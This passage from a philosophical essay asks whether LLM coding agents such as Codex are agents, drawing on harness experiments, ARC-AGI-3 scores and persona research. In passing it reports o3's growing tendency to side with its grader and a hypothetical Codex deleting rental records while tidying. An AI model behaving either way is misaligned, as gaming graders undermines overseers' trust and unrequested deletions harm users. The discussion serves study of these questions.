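Only premise 4 can go out of date. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil support it mainly with two systems from 2023. Coscientist was GPT-4 with tools for searching the web, reading equipment manuals, running code and operating a chemistry laboratory. After one prompt it could plan and perform a chemical reaction, but it kept nothing from one experiment to the next and couldn't add to its four tools. The residents of Smallville, the simulated town with the Valentine's Day party, remembered events and changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could call them genuine agents within the simulation, but in a simulated town the possible results of every action are fixed in advance.

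Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that a system might qualify as an agent if it combined Smallville's memory with Coscientist's tools and could also adapt those tools or write new ones. Its first goals could come from its designer, since they think evolution gives animals theirs. This is a large concession by the standards of the 2009 account. The two accounts even disagree about the bacterium. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that single-celled organisms fall short of agency because, although they regulate themselves, they react as their kind does, regardless of individual experience.

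Codex is close to the proposed combination. It acts on real files, it can write a script and use it as a tool, and a developer can give it somewhere to keep notes between runs. It is less clear whether Codex forms new goals as the monkey does, because most of its subgoals are steps towards the goal in the prompt.

Van Lier also contributed to a later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), which found no strong evidence that language models have genuine agency. It uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues given goals with some independence but whose objectives still come from human design. The review is mainly about conversational systems, though, and doesn't check whether anyone has since built the combination.

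### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, is concerned with moral responsibility. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure.
2. Commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker, and the ability to treat one's actions as one's own. A thermometer that reads 22 °C is about the temperature only for the people who use it.
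3. This kind of agency is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Systems based on transformers, the network design behind most language models, have neither the thoughts nor the ability.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Sampling bears on premise 4. The software samples, or draws, each token, so the same prompt can produce different answers, which may look like a choice between alternatives. Keshet replies that randomness makes the output less predictable but does not give it an author.

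He is right, but this only removes a bad reason for calling models agents. Developers can also set the software to always take the most probable token, and that wouldn't settle the question either. A person's decision might depend partly on random neural activity and still be a decision. Barandiaran and Almendros, who also deny that models are agents, warn against arguing from statistics because one can describe a human being as a collection of stochastic processes too. They say that what matters is how the processes are organised.

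Premise 4 therefore depends on the claim about meaning. Keshet argues that a model learns only how tokens relate to one another, without any contact with what the tokens refer to. He adds that training never uses sampling. That is true of text prediction, but not of the reinforcement learning that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, in which a model also learns from the results of its own output.

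Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out agents that aren't morally responsible. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is an agent but doesn't deserve moral blame.

### Goals that come from outside

A functionalist can reply that a goal is whatever plays the right part in directing behaviour, wherever it came from. If Codex keeps correcting the billing code until the invoices are right, correct invoices are its goal, just as an employee can pursue a goal that her manager set.

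Keshet answers that matching inputs to outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalism also concerns what those states do inside the system, and a functionalist would say that the right role there makes a state meaningful. Keshet would need to explain what is still missing, but he mostly repeats that something is missing.

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), objects more broadly that accounts based on internal organisation, including the one from 2009, start from systems we already regard as agents and risk excluding anything built differently. Wong thinks we need a reason to say that another design couldn't support agency. Wong also thinks behaviour alone isn't enough to establish agency, because people readily see agency in moving geometric shapes.

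Barandiaran and colleagues' reason is that failure matters to a bacterium, which may die if it swims the wrong way. If Codex leaves the invoices wrong, that harms the tool-rental company but not Codex. This difference doesn't depend on what the bacterium and Codex are made of. Suppose a program had to earn the fees for its own server by fixing code, and stopped for good when the money ran out. Its work would keep it running so that it could keep working, which is a crude version of the bacterium's loop, though people would still make and repair all the parts.

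Such a program needn't fix code any better than Codex does, or any differently. That suggests the normativity condition is a better test of whether a system has something at stake than of whether it acts.

### Causes that nobody chose

People don't choose their genes, their first language or their upbringing. If outside causes disqualify Codex, they seem to disqualify everyone.

The critics have anticipated this. Keshet doesn't require freedom from causes, only that an agent respond to reasons and regard its actions as its own. Formosa and colleagues compare a model's values to those of a person raised under severe oppression: training imposes them, and the model can't critically revise them. (Dung, by contrast, treats dependence on a designer as a matter of degree, under the dimension of autonomy.)

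This shifts the question from where values come from to whether the system can revise them. That is a plausible account of full human autonomy. But Formosa and colleagues also deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, because these systems pursue objectives that somebody set in advance. Yet they grant basic agency to bacteria, and a bacterium didn't choose to pursue survival and can't reconsider it. The bacterium differs from Codex, again, because it maintains itself, so the objection about imposed goals adds little to the 2009 account.

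### What greater capability could change

The objection that a model does nothing until someone prompts it has become weaker. In late 2026, a coding agent can work for hours after one instruction and often finishes tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Employees wait for instructions too, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that something has to set any system in motion. A person also doesn't have to point out every mistake, because Codex can detect mistakes through failed tests, as programmers often do.

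Long runs answer only some of the objections. A thousand steps towards the programmer's goal are still steps towards the programmer's goal.

| Objection | Could more capability answer it? |
|---|---|
| Errors add up over many steps | Yes, and it has done so for many tasks |
| The system acts only when prompted | Largely, although someone still gives the first instruction |
| It doesn't notice its own mistakes | Yes, where the environment gives feedback |
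| It has no history or new tools of its own | Yes, with suitable memory and permissions |
| It defends promise-keeping in one answer and promise-breaking in another | It could become consistent, but Keshet would still deny that it is committed |
| Others set its norms | No: pursuing them more skilfully doesn't make them its own |
| It doesn't produce or maintain itself | No: that needs a different organisation |
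| Its states mean nothing to it | No, because Keshet treats skilled output as simulation |

The objections that don't depend on capability would still apply to more capable models, but they aren't equally strong. An engineer can check whether a system rebuilds its own parts, and whether it would cease to exist if it failed to do so. Keshet doesn't say what evidence would show that a system's states are meaningful to it, so it is hard to see how any machine could meet that requirement. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of a genuinely digital form of agency, and Formosa and colleagues leave open the possibility of basic agency without consciousness.

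### Verdicts on the six cases

Barandiaran and Almendros discuss ChatGPT directly. Most of the other verdicts apply the arguments to new cases.

| System | The 2009 conditions | Are things up to it? | Can it commit itself? (Keshet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not an agent: the 20 °C norm is the householder's | No, as with an electric door | No, as with a thermometer |
| Plain prompted model | Not an agent | No: it keeps no history | No |
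| Chatbot with history | Not an agent, though its output affects later turns | No: it has a history but few ways to act | No |
| Fixed workflow | Not an agent | No: the designer chose the steps | No |
| Codex in an agent loop | Not an agent, though partly the source of its activity | Nearly, especially if it keeps notes between runs | No, however long it runs |
| Chess engine | Not an agent: its developers fixed winning as its goal | No: experience no longer changes what it does | No, if the argument extends beyond language models |

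Russell and Norvig's definition counts all six systems as agents and the 2009 conditions count none of them, so neither distinguishes Codex from the model that translates a letter. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test does, because Codex meets most of its requirements and the translator meets almost none.

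## What planning, memory, tools and loops add to a model

The tools, loop and notes that set Codex apart from the translator are outside the language model, so an engineer can change or remove them and measure the effect. Such experiments can show whether the parts in the component definition are separate things or just labels, and how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the harness.

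### Parts that run on separate machines

Van Duijn and colleagues summarise how an agent is built as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". In many products, the model and the harness run on different machines. Choi and colleagues explain that coding agents such as Codex CLI usually call a model on a company's remote servers, while their tools run locally in containers, which are isolated spaces for running software.

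Choi and colleagues made use of this separation. They ran each set of tasks once with a live model and recorded all its output. In later runs they replayed the recording in place of the model while the tools ran for real. They also timed each part. On coding tasks, local commands took 39% of the time on average, and waiting for the model took most of the rest. On questions about stored Wikipedia passages, local retrieval took 62%. A part's share of the time doesn't measure its importance, since a slow search may contribute nothing to the answer.

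Planning and reasoning usually both consist of text from the same network, so there is no clear boundary between them. A "planning module" may be just a call to that network with its own prompt.

### Dividing the credit between parts

Suppose an agent completes 20% of its tasks. A better planner raises this to 30%, a better action module raises it to 40%, and the two together raise it to 60%. The planner adds 10 points if we improve it first and 20 if we improve it second, so we credit it with the average, 15. The action module adds 20 points first and 30 second, so we credit it with 25. The two credits add up to the whole gain of 40 points.

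This average is called the Shapley value, and it comes from the theory of games in which players cooperate. For n parts, the credit for part i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v(S) is the success rate when the parts in S are the improved versions. The fraction gives each order of improvement the same weight.

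*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to agents with four modules. Planning breaks the task into subtasks, reasoning works out what to do next, action turns that into a concrete command, and reflection reviews what went wrong. At baseline, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, filled all four roles. The researchers then put a second model into every possible combination of roles, which makes 2⁴ = 16 versions of the agent, and measured each version's success. They tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier.

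These are some of their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the credits in percentage points:

| Task | Llama in all roles | Claude in all roles | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 5.5% | 85.3% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Operating-system commands | 1.0% | 60.8% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |
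| Robot cooperation | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |
| Online shopping | 26.3% | 32.4% | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 |

Planning gets little credit on most of these tasks, which is surprising because so many definitions of an agent include it. But each module's credit depends on how the designers divided up the work. Action gets most of the credit for formal proofs, where most of the difficulty is presumably in turning an idea into steps that a proof checker accepts. It gets little for operating-system commands, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the commands were already close to a familiar format. If the designers had asked the reasoning module to write out the exact proof steps, reasoning would have received the credit for that work instead of action.

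The modules also depend on one another. With Llama in every role, the agent solved 21.6% of algebra problems. Using Claude for planning alone gave 18.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. Using Claude for both planning and action raised the score to 63.2%, and using it for reasoning as well raised it to 78.0%. Better planning seems to have helped very little when the model responsible for acting on the plan couldn't carry it out.

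Mixing modules from different models sometimes helped, which is the best evidence that the modules are separable. Yang and colleagues used the credits to build these mixed agents. At online shopping, the mixed agent scored 43.3%, while the best agent with a single test model scored 37.5%. In mathematics, however, the mixed agent scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% that Qwen2.5-32B scored when it filled every role.

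The result for reflection is the least reliable of the four. Yang and colleagues repeated the robot task with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the baseline and checked whether each pair of models kept the same order. For reasoning, 92% of the pairs did, but for reflection only 58% did, when random ordering would give about 50%.

All 16 versions in the experiment had all four modules, and the researchers changed only which model filled each role. A credit of 1.2 points for planning on formal proofs therefore means that Claude's plans were hardly more useful than Llama's. It doesn't show how an agent would perform without a planning step, though the experiment's vocabulary makes this limit easy to miss.

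Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten parts would need 1,024 versions. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calculates similar credits from one run, using a language model to judge which pieces of text contributed to each part of the final result. The paper proves that these credits match ordinary Shapley values under standard conditions. The method is practical for long runs, but the credits are only as good as the language model's judgments.

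### Elaborate harnesses and simple ones

Two papers from 2024 gave early evidence that agents may not need separate modules for planning and reflection to do well. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues compared several elaborate agents with much simpler methods on short programming problems. One simple method was to call the model again whenever its code failed the example tests. The simple methods were about as accurate as the elaborate agents and cost far less.

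*Agentless*, by Xia, Deng and colleagues, is an open-source program that fixes bugs in real software. It finds the faulty code, writes possible repairs and tests them, always in that order. Because the model never chooses which stage comes next, Agentless is not an agent under the control definitions. It nevertheless fixed 32% of the 300 bugs in a standard test set, more than any open-source agent at the time, at a cost of about 70 cents per bug.

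Models have improved a great deal since then, and the minimal design that did well in 2025 was an agent. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford had earlier built SWE-agent, an elaborate harness with its own editing and search commands. They later released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and runs a model in a loop with a single tool, the command line. With a 2025 model, it fixed about 65% of the bugs in a later version of the same test set. Its developers explained that better models no longer needed most of the special commands.

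A harness can also succeed because of what its designers know. According to the news site The Decoder, researchers at Duke University helped test a hand-crafted harness with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The combination scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on another. The harness's strategies came from people who had studied the first game, so they deserve much of the credit for the high score.

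### Functions that moved into the model

The minimal harnesses work partly because models now learn during training to do jobs that separate software used to do. In *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), Sang and colleagues describe this as a shift from pipelines, in which outside code organises planning, tool use and memory, to "model-native" systems that learn these abilities through reinforcement learning.

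Planning is the clearest case of a function moving into the model. Methods such as Tree of Thoughts needed a separate program for planning, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that its models learn in training to write private reasoning before each reply or tool call. Image input has moved into the model too, and van Duijn and colleagues now use "LLM" to include models that process images, computer code and tool commands.

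Tool use and memory have moved only partly into the model. Training can teach a model when to search and what to write down, but the harness still runs the search and stores the notes.

Sometimes a model takes over a function from separate software, then writes new software to perform it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation behind the puzzle games, describes a test of the model in a harness that let it run its own code. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote `maze_solver.py` to find routes. It then added three more programs, one for combat, one for the patrols and one to compare its predictions with what it observed. By the end of the game, the agent had separate planning software, as some 2023 designs did, but the model had written it during the run.

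Companies also change the model and the harness together, which makes it hard to tell from their own figures how much each contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that tasks on a computer take a little over half as long as before, and attributes this to the new model combined with an updated Codex harness.

### The same model at 70% and at 100%

ARC-AGI-3 provides the cleanest recent comparison, because ARC Prize runs the same models in two harnesses. A player gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who completed the same level.

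In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, with a "provider adapter", which uses features designed by the model's developer. It scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, 81.2%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports all of these scores.

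The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize describes the standard one as a minimal interface, the same for every developer's models, that lets a model select which notes to carry forward. The other, an adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations, as Codex does. By default, neither harness includes extra tools such as code execution.

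OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time showed the model its past moves and some brief notes, but deleted its private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI observed that the model was in effect working out the game from scratch on each turn. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

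ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, fit this explanation up to a point. Developers can set how much a model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, the model does much better when it reasons at length, as one would expect if it has to reconstruct its understanding on every turn. With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly matters. OpenAI's account doesn't easily explain the first row, where the adapter still adds more than 60 points. If the model produces no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter has none to preserve, and most of the gain would have to come from how it handles the rest of the history. Testing each of OpenAI's two changes separately would settle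 this, but OpenAI reports only a single score for both together.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which score to prefer. OpenAI argues that a test never measures a model in isolation, and that a fair test should use the same settings as OpenAI's products. In a reply reported by The Decoder, ARC Prize argues that the fair way to compare models is to use a single setup without company-specific settings. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. It now publishes both scores and says they measure different things.

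That is sensible because the two scores measure different things. The standard score includes the model's skill at writing notes for itself, which matters to anyone asking what the network can do with little help. The other score is more useful to a company choosing a coding agent, since the company will get the developer's memory features anyway. OpenAI is right that neither score measures a model alone, since even the minimal harness runs the loop and stores the notes.

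The Shapley calculation works here too. The best scores of the two Astra models are:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Almost all of the 37.3-point gain from the top left to the bottom right comes from the harness. Changing the harness adds 37.2 points with the older model and 29.7 with the newer one, an average of about 33. Switching to the newer model adds 7.6 points in the standard harness and 0.1 with the adapter, an average of about 4.

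The older model had already reached 99.9% with the adapter, which left the newer one almost no room to improve. This comparison therefore doesn't show that the harness accounts for almost all of an agent's performance. In other comparisons, the model makes a large difference. Karten notes in *Continual Harness* that at the end of June 2026 the best model on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8, had a score of 1.5%. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% in a minimal harness. A model's contribution can be measured only against another model and in a particular harness.

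### Why a better score doesn't make a better case for agency

Under almost every account of agency, GPT-6.2 Astra has the same status in both harnesses, though it scores 70.3% in one and 100% in the other. In both, the same network chooses a move, observes the result and chooses again. It controls its next step in Willison's and Anthropic's sense, if a move in a game counts as a tool call. Its training, which is what matters to Butlin, was the same, and neither harness makes it maintain itself, which Barandiaran and colleagues require. Dung might rate its planning somewhat higher with the adapter, because it can stick to a plan for longer.

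Shavit and colleagues recognised that skill at a task is separate from being an agent. *Agentless*, for example, is not an agent, but it fixed more bugs than the open-source agents of its time.

A score can't fully measure how the loop matters to agency. ARC Prize tests models on its two earlier sets of puzzles by giving them a puzzle and collecting an answer, with no agent harness. That method can't be used for ARC-AGI-3, because a model called only once would have to list all its moves before seeing what the first one did. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model scores 60% in a loop and that neither the model nor the loop scores anything alone. The Shapley value then gives each 30 points, whether the loop took ten lines of code or ten thousand, because both are indispensable. This equal split doesn't mean that the two are equally intelligent, or determine whether the agent is the model or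 the whole system.

We can still learn something about agency by removing a part if the definition specifies the part's function. The feedback reading of the component definition requires an agent's later actions to depend on the results of its earlier ones. An engineer could test this on Codex by having the harness report that every test passed, whatever the real result. If Codex made the same edits as it does with accurate reports, the loop would be running but the test results would not be influencing the edits. Codex might still fix the invoices without responding to the tests, if its first correction happened to be right.

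## Which thing is the agent, and whether there is a fact about it

Shapley values divide the credit for a run among its parts, but they don't tell us which thing is the agent. When Codex corrects the tool-rental company's invoices, at least five things have some claim:

- The stored weights are the file of numbers that training produced. The same file serves every user of the model.
- The running conversation is the network at work on this one task, from the programmer's report to the closing message.
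- The character is the helpful colleague who seems to be writing and who reports that the day count is now right.
- The model with its harness is Codex as the programmer installed it, including the code that runs the tools and stores the history.
- The whole with its user is the programmer and Codex together. Between them they notice the wrong invoices and put them right.

### One run, five boundaries

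The events of the run are the same whichever candidate we call the agent, but several verdicts change because the agent's boundary determines what counts as its environment.

| Candidate | Its environment | What it retains of the run | Does it start the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | None until something runs them | Nothing | No |
| Running conversation | The harness and everything beyond it | The text so far and the network's processing of it | No |
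| Character | Whatever the text describes | What the text says it has done | No, it answers a request |
| Model with harness | The files, the tests and the programmer | The history and any saved notes | No, though it makes the later calls itself |
| Whole with its user | The company's customers and other systems | All of that, and the programmer's memory | Yes |

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an agent to have a history it can draw on. The weights have none, because running the model does not change them, but Codex has one in the text that the harness keeps. Dung's rating for autonomy is none for the weights, low for Codex, and high for the programmer and Codex together.

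*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes memory added to a language model as an attempt to simulate the persistence that the model lacks. That is fair if the agent is the model, but if the agent is Codex, the saved notes are its actual memory.

Some boundaries are also easier to check than others. *Position* (2025), which argues that agents built on language models are not normal agents, considers a model that a program calls repeatedly with no tools, external memory or accumulated context. An observer then has only the text, which makes it hard to tell where one agent ends and another begins. With Codex, an engineer can look up which folders the harness may write to and which calls belong to a given session.

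### What lasts through a conversation

Philosophers have argued over a similar list of candidates when asking what, if anything, in a language model has a mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He ties them to conversation threads, not to abstract models or pieces of hardware.

The case against treating the hardware as the agent is fairly strong. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that a single conversation may run in New York, then Texas, then California, while one processor handles many people's conversations at once. The abstract model has the opposite problem, since it stays the same across conversations while its behavior varies greatly.

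The philosopher Jonathan Birch concludes that only a transcript lasts through the conversation, and that the lasting companion is an illusion. He compares the conversation to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, where detailed notes don't turn the new doctor into the old one. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two running copies of a model are functional duplicates, unlike two doctors. If the second doctor had all the first one's memories and dispositions, the comparison would no longer support Birch.

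Beckmann and Butlin add that stored intermediate results connect the steps, as well as the transcript. The network stores these results as it processes each token and draws on them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such connections (eight in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens). Some of the information they carry looks like a plan. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", researchers found activity for the word "rabbit" before Claude began the line, and this activity shaped the words leading up to "rabbit".

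If the conversation moves to another server running the same model, that server can rebuild the stored results almost exactly from the text. A different model has to compute its own results, which might lead to "habit" instead. So Beckmann and Butlin favour a conversation on one model over a thread that continues across several.

Beckmann and Butlin are writing about minds, and the harness isn't among their candidates. It is harder to leave out the harness when the system edits files. When Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version, the next call works from that version, and any plan that was present only in the network's processing of the old text may be lost. On their reasoning, that could be a bigger break in continuity than a change of server. Yet the programmer would say that the same Codex is still fixing the same invoices, because she is tracking the task, the files and the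 harness.

### Playing an agent without being one

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model can represent agents without being one. He illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles, without author labels.

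The network's own articles were split in similar proportions: 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. He concludes that the network as a whole clearly isn't an agent with something to communicate, because its articles contradict one another. But he also concludes that it can behave like one particular author.

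This is a good argument against calling the stored weights the agent, but a much weaker one against calling the running conversation the agent. Each article in the encyclopedia was written as if by one author, and a Codex run is more like one article than like the whole encyclopedia.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor. The underlying "simulator" can produce endless characters and has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own, while a character can at least appear to have them. The paper suggests a test using twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and then names the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its answers, so it never had one in mind.

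The paper notes that a private monologue recording the object would solve this, and models now routinely write private reasoning before they reply. The "rabbit" finding suggests that models make some commitments even without writing anything down. The paper is also about models that had not gone through the reinforcement learning now used to train coding models.

Later research supports part of the role-play view and undermines part of it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) agree that models learn to simulate many characters from text, but argue that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The characters are also more structured than improvisation suggests. In a study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the internal activity for each. Four directions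 in this activity accounted for 70% of the variation among roles in Google's Gemma 2, though it took 19 in Llama 3.3. The main direction ran from the usual assistant to more fantastical characters.

Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had led it to describe itself as conscious. They left the text alone but shifted the stored results for the model's earlier replies by about 15% towards the assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, while the altered one always called itself a language model. The character therefore has a cause inside the network that an experimenter can find and change, at least in this one case.

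Other findings fit Andreas's view better. Researchers found a direction in one network that tracks how strongly the model prefers a task. When the task is writing a phishing email, the signal is weak with the usual assistant but strong with an "evil" character, so the preference seems to belong to the character rather than the weights. It is still unclear how much the persona selection model explains, and whether there are sources of agency outside the Assistant. For example, o3's tendency to side with its grader grew during training, and it might belong to the character or to something underneath it.

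The difference between being an agent and playing one matters less than it seems to when a system can act on the world. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a role-playing model can send email, the difference "starts to look a little moot". If an actor playing a burglar smashes a real window, the window is still broken. Similarly, when Codex edits `billing.py`, the file changes even if Codex is only playing a programmer.

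The character may even exist partly outside the machine. Keeling and Street compare chatting to the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which two players sustain the characters of a ruthless queen and her bard by responding to each other. They argue that user and model likewise sustain a character together, each predicting what the other will do, and that the character's mind is spread over both. The character can then survive a change of server or even of model. This is plausible for a long personal conversation, but less so for Codex, which may make hundreds of tool calls while the programmer is away.

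### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular social settings. On this view, agency is not located inside a system, wherever its boundary is drawn. Following the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, they divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others evaluate the behaviour, recognise a right to it, or impose a duty to do it.

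Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an agent from the 1990s, including those of Russell and Norvig, Wooldridge and Jennings, and Franklin and Graesser. All six include control and composition, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any part of accountability. They think the omission has become dangerous, because a company could blame the "agent" it sells for harm that the company caused. They call this "agency washing".

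Suppose Codex deletes last year's rental records while tidying up. The company will ask the programmer why she let it, and may complain to OpenAI, but nobody will expect Codex to make amends. Timaite and Castelle ask whether a user would blame an AI agent, or give it a present and expect one back, and they think such questions still sound absurd. They accept that law or custom could someday make people treat some machines as answerable. They point out that California has already granted and revoked a limited licence of this kind for self-driving cars.

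Timaite and Castelle are right that calling Codex an agent doesn't settle who should answer for the deleted records. But it doesn't follow that agency is only a matter of attribution. Their own account includes control and anticipation, and an investigator can check whether Codex had permission to delete records and whether its reasoning mentioned the consequences. Accusing the company of agency washing also seems to imply that it gets some fact wrong. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the company breaks a fair social arrangement rather than misdescribing a hidden property. Even then, a fair arrangement would have to depend partly on who could have prevented the damage.

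### Four choices behind a verdict

If each candidate gets a different verdict, perhaps agency is always relative to how we describe a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is, because each of four conditions for agency, based on those of 2009, depends on a prior choice.

The clearest case is the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. In an example borrowed from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person is holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we might count the stick as part of them or as part of the surroundings.

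What counts as the source of an action depends on which variables we use. We don't say that a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball was the source of its fall, whereas a bird does seem to be the source of its flapping. But Kenton and colleagues' method for making such judgements can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.

Having a goal isn't enough to distinguish agents from other things, because any behaviour fits some goal. A boulder can be described as wanting to stay where it is. Similarly, if the reward is 0 for every action in every state, every policy is optimal, including a rock's. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as Dennett's view that we should attribute goals to something when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour.

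Adaptation depends on what we count as a change: the thermostat adapts in its output but not in its rule.

Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to one. They argue for this philosophically, and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

### Whether the choices are arbitrary

They also call the choices "arbitrary", which is a stronger claim, because a result can depend on a choice without being subjective. For example, a passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to her seat and 105 km/h relative to the track. Her speed depends on the frame, but anyone can convert one figure into the other. The comparison is incomplete, since nobody has yet found a rule for converting verdicts about agency between frames.

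The best place to draw the agent's boundary often depends on the question we are asking. If an engineer wants to know whether Codex can use what it learned last week, she should include the harness, because it holds last week's notes. If she wants to know whether a new model needs fewer notes, she should include only the model. Whether to include Bohr's stick also depends on the activity.

Some choices of boundary also make no difference. Codex's next edit depends on the result of its last test whether we treat the history as part of the agent or as part of its environment. A rock doesn't respond to test results under any sensible boundary. The frame matters much more for the frozen chess engine, because including its training process can reverse the verdict. Abel and colleagues show that different frames can give different verdicts in many cases, which leaves room for cases where every reasonable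 frame gives the same one.

Their argument about goals is strongest when we can only observe a system. They acknowledge that intervening can narrow down its goals, as swapping the cheese did for the mouse. They also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. If such standards exist, the choice of frame isn't arbitrary, though the answer still depends on the frame.

### An objective test with a hidden choice

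Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of someone's perspective instead of the system itself. They look for a condition in how a system turns input into output, and distinguish three classes. With I for the input, R for the output and ε for random noise, these are:

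| Class | Formula | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | The system only scales its input, by a factor α that doesn't depend on it | A simple reflex |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | A fixed rule T transforms the input and may use memory | A memristor, an electrical part whose resistance depends on past current |
| III | R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, with T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t) | The rule itself changes in response to the system's own output | Living networks of neurons |

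They hold that an agent must be in Class III, but that being in Class III isn't enough. In simulations, they compared a thermostatic switch, an ordinary memristor and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. The relation between input and output drifted over time only in the last. The test has advantages, since it applies equally to silicon and living tissue and anyone can repeat the measurement.

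Kagan and colleagues classify thermostats inconsistently. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although a bang-bang controller also switches fully on or off. The switch in their simulation flips at fixed intervals regardless of input, so it is more like a timer. A living-room thermostat has two temperature limits, and at a temperature between them, such as 20 °C, the heating may be on or off depending on which limit the room last passed. This dependence on the past counts as memory by their own standard, so the living-room thermostat belongs in Class II.

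A deeper difficulty is that the line between Classes II and III depends on what we call the rule. The adaptive memristor has a fast internal state η, a sensitivity A and an offset b. All three change according to fixed equations. If we group them into a single state z = (η, A, b), we can write

z_{t+1} = F(z_t, I_t)  
R_t = H(z_t, I_t)

where F and H never change. The same device is now a fixed rule with memory, which is Class II.

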